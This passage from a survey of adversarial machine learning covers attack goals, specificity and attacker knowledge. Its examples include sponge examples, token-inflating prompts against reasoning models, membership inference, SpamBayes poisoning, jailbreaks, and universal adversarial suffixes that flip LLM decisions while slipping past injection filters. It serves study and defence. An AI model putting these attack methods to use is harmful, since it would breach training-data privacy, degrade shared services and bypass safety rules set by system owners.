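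Gu and colleagues give figures for one such attack, Groundswell. Its most aggressive form raised the number of candidate boxes 188-fold, from 101 to about 19,000. The time per image rose only 2.7-fold, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, because the rest of the pipeline takes as long as before. The detector also found only 18% of the objects it had found without the attack. A gentler form preserved 64% of them and took 24.0 milliseconds, which is within the 30-millisecond limit that Groundswell's designers had chosen for a self-driving car. The only version that exceeded the limit therefore also made the detector miss most of the objects it would otherwise have found, which makes it an integrity attack as well.

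In an independent evaluation that Gu and colleagues describe, Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks of this type, and none transferred between versions or sizes of the detector. The attacker would therefore have to know exactly which model the car used, which is another reason to doubt that these attacks are practical.

Language models are easier to slow down because they keep generating tokens (words or pieces of words) until they produce a stop marker. An input that delays the marker takes more computation to answer. Researchers evolved the first attacks of this kind, called sponge examples, by repeatedly selecting the strings that took longest to process, then recombining and mutating them. A 50-character input raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translation service from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites this 6,000-fold increase for both energy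 and latency, but it is a measurement of latency. The largest increase in energy use that the researchers measured or simulated was 26-fold.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, give the attacker more to work with. To compare attacks on them, Gu and colleagues define an amplification factor:

$$AF_M(x^{adv}) = \frac{M(x^{adv})}{\operatorname{median}_{x_0 \in \mathcal{B}} M(x_0)}$$

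$M$ is the quantity the tester measures, such as seconds, joules or tokens. The numerator is the value of $M$ for the attacker's input $x^{adv}$, and the denominator is the median of $M$ over $\mathcal{B}$, a set of comparable harmless inputs.

How strong an attack appears can depend heavily on the harmless inputs it is compared with. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) reports prompts that made ten models write 18,759 tokens on average, up to 6.9 times as many as harmless questions did. That ratio uses the mean of two sets of harmless questions. It would be about 16 against SimpleQA alone, whose short factual questions produced 1,158 tokens, and 4.4 against SimpleBench, which produced 4,268. The attack caused only 1.56 times as much reasoning as problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, so a legitimate user who asks such problems costs the provider nearly two-thirds as much per question as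 the attacker.

Whether slowing a model makes the service unavailable depends on the system around it. A provider may already cap the length of answers, which limits how much an attack can slow the model. But slow requests can build up in a shared queue and delay customers who sent nothing unusual. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the delay that other users experience during an attack, including the slowest 1% of their requests.

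"Sponge Examples" suggests a simple defence: measure how much time or energy natural inputs take, and abort any request that takes far more. This would protect a phone's battery. It is less useful in a car, which can't skip a frame without some safe fallback, and a strict limit on a reasoning model would also cut off the mathematics student.

### Privacy: what the model gives away

A privacy violation leaks restricted information about the training data or the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues note that this would fall under confidentiality in traditional security taxonomies, since the leaked information can include trade secrets such as a model's parameters (the target of model extraction). For generative systems, it can also include documents that the application can look up.

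In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the training set learns that the neighbour has the disease.

Researchers define success with a game between a challenger and an attacker:

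1. The challenger draws a training set from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger tosses a coin. On heads, it picks a record from the training set, and on tails, a new record from the same population.
3. The attacker receives the record, queries the model, and guesses which way the coin fell.

Random guessing is right half the time. A simple method can do better because training lowers the model's loss on the training data. The attacker calculates the loss on the record and guesses "member" if it is below a fixed threshold, such as the average training loss. This method is weak because some records, such as a clear photograph of a cat, are easy to classify confidently even if the model never trained on them.

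Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, deal with this by judging every record against its own baseline. Their Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) trains a number of stand-in models, called shadow models, some with the record in their training data and some without it. For each one, it takes the probability $p$ that the model assigns to the record's correct label and converts it to

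$$\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This spreads out probabilities close to 1 and gives values that roughly follow a bell curve. LiRA fits one curve to the values from models trained on the record and another to the values from models that were not, then calculates how much more likely the target model's value is under the first curve than under the second.

Suppose the target model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, so that $\phi \approx 4.6$. If the shadow models that trained on the record average 5, the others average 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is

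$$e^{(4.6-2)^2/2 \;-\; (4.6-5)^2/2} \approx 27$$

which is strong evidence of membership. For the clear photograph of a cat, both groups might average 4.6. The ratio would then be 1, and the same 0.99 would reveal nothing.

Carlini and colleagues also changed how researchers score these attacks. Earlier work mostly reported average accuracy, which doesn't show whether an attack can identify anyone with confidence. For example, two hypothetical attacks might each be tried on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members.

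| | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Accuracy | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 6,000 | 5,000 | 55% | 55% |
| Attack B | 1,000 | 10 | 55% | 99% |

The accuracies are almost identical, but attack A is barely better than guessing for any individual, while attack B exposes 1,000 people with near certainty. A more useful measure is the true positive rate (the share of members that the attack flags) at a very low false positive rate (the share of non-members it flags by mistake). Attack B has a true positive rate of 10% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less. Most earlier attacks did poorly by this standard, and LiRA was ten times as powerful at low false positive rates.

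Even this measure can overstate how well an attack works, because half the candidates in the game are members. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, attack B would flag 990 non-members for every 1,000 members, and about half its flags would be wrong.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes LiRA as still widely regarded as the best black-box attack at extremely low false positive rates. It also reports that LiRA's success is closely related to the ratio of the model's loss on test data to its loss on training data. A developer can calculate that ratio without running an attack and use it as a warning that a model has memorised too much.

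### Reconstruction and property inference

Reconstruction recovers the contents of a training record. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) treats membership inference as the most general form of leakage and data extraction as a stronger attack. This ordering makes sense because an attacker who can recover a patient's record from a model usually also knows that the record was in the training data. Attribute inference is a milder form of reconstruction in which the attacker already knows most of a record and fills in a sensitive field.

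Reconstruction attacks differ in what they recover and what the attacker must already have. Model inversion, an early method, produces a typical example of a class, which may resemble the training images without being one of them. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a method that recovers an actual training record, but only if the attacker has all the others. A third method recovers training data from the parameters of a neural network with two output classes, without requiring the other records.

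Property inference attacks try to learn something about the training dataset as a whole, such as what fraction of a lender's customers had missed a payment. In the property inference game, the challenger trains models on datasets with different fractions, and the attacker has to tell which model was trained on which dataset. An attacker can win without learning anything about any individual customer, so the lender may be the only victim.

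This difference affects which defences work. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence the trained model, usually by adding noise during training, so it limits both membership inference and reconstruction. Vassilev and colleagues cite several papers in which it failed to stop property inference, as one might expect, because limiting the influence of each customer's record doesn't hide totals across all customers.

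The categories can still be hard to separate. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem et al., 2022) writes the games for these attacks in a common form. It proves that one scenario that the literature had described as a variant of membership inference is a combination of membership and property inference.

### Misuse: is a jailbreak a separate goal?

Vassilev and colleagues define misuse enablement as deliberately getting around technical restrictions that a generative system's owner places on its use. These restrictions might come from safety training or the system prompt. A jailbreak prompt is the best-known method, and fine-tuning a model until it stops refusing is another. The definition does not specify what the attacker wants to do with the output, because the same techniques tend to work for many kinds of misuse.

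Testers usually measure success as the share of forbidden requests that the model answers. They also need to check whether the answers are useful, because an answer with useless instructions breaks the owner's rule but doesn't help the attacker.

The main argument for treating misuse as a separate goal is that it harms different people. When a hidden instruction in a web page makes an assistant recommend a fraudulent product, the victim is the user who trusted the recommendation. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets what they asked for. The victims are people outside the conversation, such as the targets of a phishing campaign, and the system's owner, whose rules the attacker has broken. The output may also be accurate, in which case a measure of correctness would count the attack as good performance.

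*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It describes integrity attacks as causing false descriptions or faulty reasoning while the model typically stays within its content policy, and jailbreaks as attacks on the policy. Of the 65 works it characterises in detail, 20 concern integrity and 21 concern the new category, safety and jailbreaks.

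The opposing view is that a jailbreak is an integrity violation under NIST's own wording. NIST describes an integrity violation as making a system perform badly against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants, which covers jailbreaks if one of those objectives is to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak also fits the 2006 definition, because a model that screens requests is doing the job of an intrusion detector, and a harmful request that gets past it is a false negative. Earlier integrity attacks could also harm people other than the system's operator, since malware that evades a company's scanner may go on to attack the company's customers.

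Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different parts of the system. A jailbreak violates the integrity of the component that is supposed to refuse, and a team testing only that component can measure its miss rate as they would a spam filter's. For the whole product, a separate misuse category is more useful because it leads testers to consider harm to people who never use the product, which accuracy and user complaints won't reveal.

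### The empty cells

Biggio and Roli's 2017 table arranges the main attacks by the attacker's goal and the data the attacker controls. Two of its six cells contain only a dash. The version below fills in those two cells and adds a row for misuse.

| Goal | Attacker controls test data | Attacker controls training data |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Evasion | Poisoning that lets later attacks through, including backdoors |
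| Availability | Empty in 2017; now energy-latency attacks such as sponge examples | Poisoning that maximises errors; now also sponge poisoning |
| Privacy | Model extraction and model inversion | Empty in 2017; now poisoning that strengthens property inference |
| Misuse (not in the original) | Jailbreak prompts | Poisoned preference data that plants a universal jailbreak |

The cell for availability at deployment was probably empty because Biggio and Roli's table described availability attacks as misclassifications that compromise normal operation. An altered input normally causes an error only on that input and leaves other users' results unchanged. Without interfering with training, an attacker can harm other users only through something all users share, such as computing time. Barreno and colleagues suggested this in 2010 with their example of a spam filter that is slow to process images.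 Sponge examples fit the cell only if the column's definition no longer depends on errors.

Attackers can cause the same delay by tampering with training. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022), Cinà, Demontis and colleagues used this approach to make the finished model use more energy on every input. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and the attack almost completely cancelled this benefit by leaving few zeros among the model's internal values. The attacker needs to control only a few of the model's updates, as a contractor or a participant in federated learning might.

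The other dash was for privacy attacks at training time, but poisoning the training data can help an attacker learn about the rest of it. Vassilev and colleagues cite two groups who showed that an attacker can add examples related to a property of interest, then query the trained model. The added examples make the model's answers depend more strongly on how common the property is in the training data. One of the groups could recover the exact fraction of the data with that property.

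The empty cells were therefore a reasonable guide to where to look for new attacks, but not to how hard those attacks would be to find or how much damage they would do. The table also had no row for misuse until someone added one, so filling every cell does not prove that the list of goals is complete.

Keeping timing and goal on separate axes also avoids double counting. Jain and colleagues say they sort attacks by objective, but one of their four families, poisoning and backdoors, is defined by timing. So they had to list a paper on jailbreaking through a planted backdoor under two families. In the table above, that paper belongs in one cell, misuse through training data.

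### One technique, several goals

Some techniques can serve several of these goals. The index of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues lists prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, always with the same identifier, NISTAML.018. The attacker changes only the wording of the injected instruction, which might tell the model to write without stopping (availability), recommend a certain company (integrity), reveal the system prompt (privacy) or ignore a safety rule (misuse).

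The index assigns identifiers inconsistently. Data poisoning has the same identifier under availability and integrity, but model poisoning has a different one under each, and a third under "supply chain attacks". The index lists that last heading alongside the goals, although it describes how an attacker gets in. Anyone who tallies incidents by identifier will therefore count some techniques once and others several times.

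Attackers can also use the same weakness for more than one goal. The running time of non-maximum suppression depends on what the detector has found, which is why phantom boxes slow it down. Timing the detector therefore also reveals something about its internal results, and Gu and colleagues describe work that used this information to improve black-box evasion attacks. Making the step take constant time would stop the leak, but capping the number of boxes might not, since the time could still vary below the cap.

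## How specific the attack is: chosen victims and chosen errors

Two attacks with the same goal can differ in how specific they are. A company may want a spam filter to hide one particular order sent to a competitor, while a spammer may want the filter to block so much legitimate mail that its owner switches it off. Researchers call the first attack targeted and the second indiscriminate.

In much of the work on deep networks, "targeted" has another meaning. It describes an attack that has to produce one particular wrong answer, such as making a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. An attack can be targeted in either sense without the other, so a claim that a model "resists targeted attacks" is ambiguous unless the tester says which sense applies.

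### Which inputs, and which wrong answer

The Berkeley taxonomy covers only the choice of inputs. Barreno and colleagues restricted their 2010 analysis to classifiers with two classes, where each input can be misclassified in only one way. For example, a spam filter that misclassifies a spam message can only label it legitimate. When a model has 28 or 1,000 classes, an attacker may care which wrong class it returns.

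Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, therefore added a separate property when they extended poisoning attacks to more than two classes. Biggio and Roli use the same pair of definitions:

- **Attack specificity** is about inputs. The attack is targeted if it must affect a specific set of samples, such as those of one user or service, and indiscriminate if any sample will do.
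- **Error specificity** is about outputs. The attack is error-specific if the model must return one particular wrong class, and error-generic if any wrong class will do.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), offers "sample-specific" and "sample-generic" as clumsier but hard-to-misread alternatives to "targeted" and "indiscriminate".

The other usage was already established by then. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) distinguish four goals: lowering the model's confidence, causing any misclassification, producing some input that the model puts in a chosen class, and making the model put a specific input in a chosen class. They call the third goal "targeted misclassification", even though the input can be meaningless noise. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*,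 Carlini and Wagner (2016) call an altered image targeted if the attacker chose its wrong class in advance. Biggio and Roli don't use the word this way because it conflicts with the older usage.

The newer usage probably comes from the way researchers test image classifiers. They take a standard collection of images and alter each one separately, so every attack starts from a given input and only the wrong answer is left to choose.

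A road-sign classifier can illustrate all four combinations.

| | One particular wrong answer (error-specific) | Any wrong answer (error-generic) |
|---|---|---|
| **Chosen input (targeted)** | Stickers on the stop sign at one junction make cars read it as a speed limit | Stickers on that sign make cars read it as anything except "stop" |
| **Any input (indiscriminate)** | A backdoor makes the model read any sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit | Poisoned training data make the model misread as many signs as possible |

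An attack can be called "indiscriminate" either because any one success is enough or because it aims to cause many errors. In one of Barreno and colleagues' examples, a spammer has many variants of an advertisement and needs only one to get through. This is easier than getting a single fixed message past the filter, because the spammer has more chances. An attacker who wants to block most of a company's mail has to make the filter fail on a large share of its inputs, which is usually harder. A tester should therefore measure whether any variant succeeds in the first case and how many messages are affected in the second.

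How many inputs an attack targets is also a separate question from how many victims it targets. A malware author may need to get a single file past every company's scanner, while someone with a grudge may want to block all of one person's mail. Huang and colleagues describe specificity as a continuous spectrum, but given these cases, it seems better to state the inputs and the victims separately.

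### The two objectives

In the earlier example of an altered road-sign photograph, any wrong answer would do. That error-generic attacker maximises the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score. An error-specific attacker who wants class $t$ instead maximises the score of $t$ minus the highest other score, where $s_l(x')$ is again the score of class $l$ on the altered input $x'$:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{specific}}(x') = s_t(x') - \max_{l \neq t} s_l(x')$$

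In both cases the attack succeeds when the objective rises above zero.

Suppose a model gives an image scores of 2.0 for class A, 1.5 for B and −1.0 for C, and the true class is A. The error-generic objective starts at 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5, so an attacker who will accept any error has a gap of 0.5 to close. For an attacker who needs the answer C, the objective starts at −1.0 − 2.0 = −3.0, so the gap is 3.0. An attacker who needs B has the same gap as one who will accept any error, because B already has the second-highest score.

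Lowering the true class's score is enough for an error-generic attack but may not be for an error-specific one. Suppose the attacker reduces the score of the true class, A, from 2.0 to −1.1 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The error-generic objective rises to 2.6 and the model predicts B. C now scores higher than A but still trails B by 2.5, so an attacker who wants the model to predict C has to raise C's score, lower B's, or both.

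These score gaps don't directly determine how much of the image the attacker has to change, because a small change to the pixels might move C's score a lot and B's hardly at all. Still, an error-generic attack is never harder than an error-specific one under the same constraints, since any altered image classified as C also counts as an error. With only two classes, the two objectives are identical.

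Carlini and Wagner considered only error-specific attacks for this reason. They describe an error-generic attack as a faster but often less accurate alternative to attacking every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input. They measured how hard it was to reach a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they approximated the easiest and hardest by trying 100 random classes. A defence can look much stronger against the hardest class than against the easiest, so a developer claiming that a model is robust should report results for the easiest. An attack that reaches even the hardest class is stronger evidence of weakness.

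Papernot and colleagues developed a method that could make a handwritten-digit recognition network classify any digit as any other. It had a success rate of 97.1%, while changing 4.02% of the pixels on average.

For poisoning attacks, Muñoz-González and colleagues express both kinds of specificity through a set of labelled examples that the attacker uses to score each attempt. An error-generic attacker wants the poisoned model to have a high loss on these examples. An error-specific attacker first replaces their labels with the desired wrong answers and then wants a *low* loss:

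$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{generic}} = L(\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{val}, \hat{w}) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{A}_{\text{specific}} = -L(\hat{\mathcal{D}}'_{val}, \hat{w})$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the parameters after training on the poisoned data, $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{val}$ is the set of examples with their true labels, and $\hat{\mathcal{D}}'_{val}$ is the same set with the attacker's labels. The attacker can leave some labels correct so that the model still works for everyone else. The attack specificity depends on which examples the attacker relabels, and the error specificity depends on what the new labels are.

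### Two attacks on one spam filter

The Berkeley group's experiments on SpamBayes compare an indiscriminate attack with a targeted one on the same filter. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) reported the first results, and Barreno and colleagues added more in 2010. The indiscriminate attack is the dictionary attack described earlier. The targeted one, the focused attack, is the attack on a competitor's order, also described earlier, and uses only words that the attacker expects in that message. In both, the attacker can write anything in the body of a message but has little control over the headers. The filter always receives the attack messages correctly labelled as spam, so careful labelling doesn't help against either attack.

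Both attacks exploit the way SpamBayes scores words. For each word $w$, the filter calculates

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{r_{\text{spam}}(w)}{r_{\text{spam}}(w) + r_{\text{legit}}(w)}$$

where $r_{\text{spam}}(w)$ is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and $r_{\text{legit}}(w)$ is the share of legitimate messages that do. A score near 1 indicates spam and a score near 0 indicates legitimate mail. The filter then pulls the score towards a default value, strongly for words it has rarely seen and weakly for common ones.

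If "invoice" appears in 100 of an inbox's 5,000 legitimate messages and 5 of its 5,000 spam messages, its score is about 0.05. After the filter trains on 101 attack messages that contain the word, the score rises to about 0.51. SpamBayes ignores words with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, so "invoice" no longer counts in a message's favour. A rarer word, found in 10 legitimate messages and no spam, would go from 0 to about 0.91 (before SpamBayes adjusts it towards the default) and become strong evidence of spam. Huang and colleagues point out that rare words are the easiest to corrupt but are also less likely to appear in the victim's future mail.

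To classify a message, SpamBayes combines the scores of up to 150 of its most informative words into one number between 0 and 1. By default, it labels the message legitimate up to 0.15, spam above 0.9, and unsure in between. Nelson and colleagues note that adding a word to an attack message doesn't affect the scores of other words, and that raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message. Adding more words therefore doesn't weaken the attack, though it makes the attack messages longer.

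This makes the two attacks versions of the same one. Let $p(m)$ be the probability, as far as the attacker knows, that the next legitimate message is $m$, and let $I(m, a)$ be the spam score of $m$ once the filter has trained on the attack message $a$. The attacker looks for the attack message that gives the highest expected score:

$$a^{\star} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{m} p(m)\, I(m, a)$$

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every possible word, while one who knows the exact message needs to include only the words in it.

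The researchers drew their mail from a public collection of 92,189 messages, based on the energy company Enron's email archive. The table gives the 2010 results for training inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, with attack messages making up 1%. It shows how the filter labelled legitimate mail in general under the dictionary attacks, and how it labelled the target message across 35 focused attacks.

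| Attack | Labelled legitimate | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Common words from Usenet | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word (simulated) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |
| Focused, 10% of words guessed | 78% | 22% | 0.0% |
| Focused, 30% guessed | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| Focused, 50% guessed | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| Focused, 90% guessed | 0.0% | 21% | 79% |
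| Focused, 100% guessed | 0.0% | 14% | 86% |

Even rough knowledge of how people write made the dictionary attack stronger. A list of 90,000 words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, worked better than an English dictionary of 98,568 words because it included slang and common misspellings. In the focused attack, guessing 30% of the target's words was enough to change its label 70% of the time.

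Error specificity also matters for SpamBayes, which labels messages "legitimate", "unsure" or "spam". When the attacker guessed half the words, the focused attack succeeded about 94% of the time if any label other than "legitimate" counts, but only 23% of the time if the label must be "spam". The relevant figure depends on the victim's email program. Some programs move unsure messages to a separate folder that the user seldom checks, while others leave them in the inbox, where the attack achieves nothing.

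The 2008 experiments used larger inboxes. With 10,000 training messages and 1% contamination, the Usenet attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. For the focused attack, Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000, or 6% (the paper prints 16%). When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in each target message, the attack changed the label of 60% of the 20 targets. This is slightly below the 2010 figure despite the heavier contamination, but with so few targets the difference may be chance.

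The dictionary attack is larger than its message count suggests. Attack messages amounting to 2% of the 10,000-message inbox contained about 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as all the original mail. A defender who checked message length would notice them at once. The focused attacker can send much shorter messages, because an attacker who knows about the victim needs fewer words.

A narrow attack can be harder to stop than a broad one. Barreno and colleagues tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, which trains small filters with and without each new message and compares their accuracy on a set of known mail. If the message does significant harm, the defence removes it from the training data. It caught every dictionary attack message, but only 7% of the focused attack messages when the attacker had guessed 10% of the words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all.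 In that last case, the filter still labelled 66% of the targets as spam. This is probably because a focused attack is aimed at one future message, which may have little in common with the past mail used for the comparison.

### One change that works on many inputs

An indiscriminate attacker can prepare a separate change for every input, but it is cheaper to find one change that works on most of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such changes exist for image classifiers. A universal perturbation is a single pattern $v$ that the attacker adds to any image $x$. It has to satisfy two conditions:

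$$\lVert v \rVert_p \le \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The pattern's size can be at most $\xi$, and it must change the model's answer $\hat{k}$ on at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the images in the distribution $\mu$. "Universal" therefore means "works on most images". The condition compares the new answer with the model's original answer rather than the correct label, so it also counts the occasional image where the pattern corrects a mistake.

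To find the pattern, the researchers started with $v = 0$ and went through a set of images one at a time. Whenever $v$ failed to change the model's prediction for an image, they computed the smallest addition that would change it, added that to $v$, and scaled the result back if it exceeded the size limit. They repeated this until the pattern changed the prediction for enough of the images.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" reports tests of patterns built from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and added to 50,000 others. The patterns changed each pixel value by at most 10, on a scale of 0 to 255, and changed the answer on 77.8% to 93.7% of the new images, depending on the network. For one network, GoogLeNet, a pattern built from just 500 photographs, fewer than the number of classes, still worked on more than 30% of the new images. Retraining another network on perturbed images helped only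 a little, since a new pattern still changed its answer on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%.

The attack was error-generic, meaning it did not target a particular wrong label, but the wrong answers clustered on a few labels. This made the results fairly predictable, which an attacker who wanted one of those labels could exploit.

Universality, where one change works on many inputs, differs from transfer, where a change prepared on one model works on another. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built a pattern for the VGG-19 network that changed its answer on 77.8% of new images, which demonstrates universality. The same pattern worked on 53.6% to 73.5% of images given to five other networks. This second result combines universality and transfer, both of which an attacker needs when they know neither the image nor the model.

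The language model equivalent of a universal perturbation is a universal prompt, often a suffix that the attacker adds to many different requests. The terms are less settled here. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "transfer" for a suffix that works on other prompts, which is universality in the sense above. The paper also suggests why some suffixes work on more prompts than others. Models have a "refusal direction", a pattern in their internal activations associated with refusing a request, and the suffixes that worked on more prompts tended to push the activations further away from it.

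*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) tests separately whether a suffix works on new examples and whether it works against another model. For the first test, the researchers built one suffix from 10 examples and tried it on 198 others from the same collection, then on 500 from a different one.

Optimising a suffix harder for one prompt can make it less universal. *AnchorRep* (2026) describes suffixes made for a single harmful request and tried on 29 others. The attack's loss measures how far a suffix is from getting the desired answer to its original request, so a low loss normally counts as success. But the low-loss suffixes worked on the other requests only 46.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for suffixes with a loss of 1.5 or more. One hypothesis is that the low-loss suffixes fit the wording of the original request too closely. Testing a suffix only on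 the prompt that produced it may therefore not show how well it works on others.

Universal changes can even help with a targeted attack. *FlipJev* (October 2026) tested suffixes on models that read a document and return a decision. A single suffix per dataset, chosen from up to 5,000 candidates, flipped the decision on 114 of 264 documents not used in the search (43%). A harmless note flipped none. Searching for a separate suffix for each document, with 2,000 queries each, succeeded on only 32%. The universal suffix did better on four of the nine datasets, on one of them by 63% to 5%.

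With unlimited queries, a separate search would do at least as well, because it could also find the universal suffix. The result therefore depends on queries being limited, and it means that an attacker interested in a single document may do best to practise on other documents first. Using a universal suffix on a new document takes no further queries, so a limit on suspicious queries about that document would not stop the attack. The suffixes were also short and contained no commands, so a filter that looks for injected instructions would probably miss them.

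## What the attacker knows: white-box, grey-box and black-box

With the same filter and method, the focused attack on SpamBayes worked far better when the attacker could guess more of the target email's words. Researchers usually sort an attacker's knowledge into three levels: white-box (full), grey-box (partial) and black-box (minimal). They disagree about the boundaries, so it is easier to start with the separate things an attacker can know.

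### Four components of knowledge

Biggio and Roli distinguish four cases using their tuple of data, features, algorithm and parameters, $\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$. Hats again mark estimates.

| Case | Usual label | Attacker's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | White-box | $(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$ |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data | Grey-box | $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, f, \hat{w})$ |
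| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner | Grey-box | $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$ |
| "Zero knowledge" | Black-box | $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \hat{\mathcal{X}}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$ |

Testers measure the worst case by assuming the attacker has perfect knowledge of the target. An attacker with surrogate data knows the target's type, such as a neural network with a certain architecture (the arrangement of its layers), but lacks its training data and trains a substitute model on other data. An attacker with a surrogate learner knows neither the type nor the training data.

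The surrogate-learner case also covers attackers who know the algorithm but cannot optimise against it. A decision tree, for instance, classifies an input by a series of yes-or-no tests. Most small changes to the input leave every result the same, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. The attacker can instead prepare the attack on a neural network and then try it on the tree.

The notation doesn't show how good an estimate is. An attacker with 99% of the training data and one with a hundred similar examples both have $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$. The components also overlap, because an attacker who has the data, features and algorithm can repeat the training. Huang and colleagues point out that such an attacker can reconstruct the classifier exactly, which is true of SpamBayes because it calculates its scores from word counts. But neural network training usually starts from random parameters,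 so repeating it gives a similar model with different parameters.

### Why knowledge is never zero

Several groups have attacked models using only the models' answers to their queries, and some claimed to need no substantial knowledge of the features, algorithm or training data. Biggio and Roli object that these attackers always know something.

They give the example of an attacker who tries to get past a malware detector by adding code that never runs. This might work against a detector that analyses the program file. If the detector instead runs the program and monitors its behaviour, the extra code has no effect, and the attacker learns nothing because the detector's output doesn't change. To make progress, the attacker has to know or find out what type of feature the detector uses. With image classifiers, this is obvious because the features are the pixels.

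The same applies to the training data. An attacker who knows that a model distinguishes between animal species also knows that its developer trained it on pictures of those animals, and can collect similar ones. An attacker with "zero knowledge" can therefore estimate every part of the system but cannot be certain of any of it.

### How to train a surrogate

A surrogate gives the attacker a model whose parameters they do know. Zhang and Li (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, describe a method that Papernot and co-workers developed for attacking a model behind an online service:

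1. The attacker creates a set of artificial inputs, sends them to the target and records the label it returns for each.
2. The attacker picks a learning algorithm and trains a surrogate on these labelled inputs.
3. Using the surrogate's parameters, the attacker computes adversarial examples that fool it.
4. The attacker sends those examples to the target.

The fourth step is a transfer attack. The attacker can also use the target's outputs to improve the surrogate and try again, but this takes more queries.

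An attacker who already has suitable labelled data can skip the queries in the first step. Vassilev and colleagues cite several papers that train a group of surrogates without querying the target. Liu and colleagues' version, as Zhang and Li describe it, looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$-\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, p_i(x')\Big) + \lambda\, d(x, x')$$

$p_i(x')$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ gives to the attacker's chosen wrong class, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. The second term penalises distance from the original image $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. With two equally weighted surrogates, an image that gets probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has a first term of about 0.69, while one that gets 0.8 from both has about 0.22. The attacker therefore prefers the image that fools both models, since it is less likely to depend on a peculiarity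 of one of them.

Attacks using surrogate models have also worked outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who evaded Proofpoint's email protection system by training their own model and using what they learned from it against the real system.

### Why attacks transfer

A linear model shows how a change prepared on one model can work on another. In an example from Zhang and Li, the model has ten inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1. For one set of input values, the score is −3, which corresponds to a 5% probability of class 1. The attacker moves every input by 0.5 in the direction of its weight's sign, which raises the score to 2 and the probability to 88%.

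Suppose a second model also starts at −3, and nine of its ten weights have the same signs as the first model's. The same change adds 4.5 through the nine matching weights and subtracts 0.5 through the other, so the score rises to 1 and the probability to 73%. If only five signs match, the effects cancel and the score stays at −3. The attacker doesn't need to know the second model's weights, but those weights have to resemble the first model's for the attack to work.

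It is less clear whether this explains transfer between deep networks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) review the hypotheses in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*. Some researchers proposed that different models learn similar weights, but others found dissimilar weights in models trained on ImageNet. Another proposal is that models trained for the same task learn similar features or draw similar boundaries between classes, even when their weights differ. A third is that the spaces of changes that fool different models overlap. Tramèr and colleagues found such overlap, and estimated that the space had about 25 dimensions for a model of handwritten digits. Spaces with more dimensions are more likely to overlap.

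Zhang and Li measure transfer by the share of adversarial examples built on one model that also work on another. They report higher rates between models with similar architectures, for models with few parameters and high test accuracy, and for larger changes to the input. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Demontis and colleagues, which found that the transfer of both evasion and poisoning attacks depends mainly on how vulnerable the target is to begin with and how complex the surrogate is.

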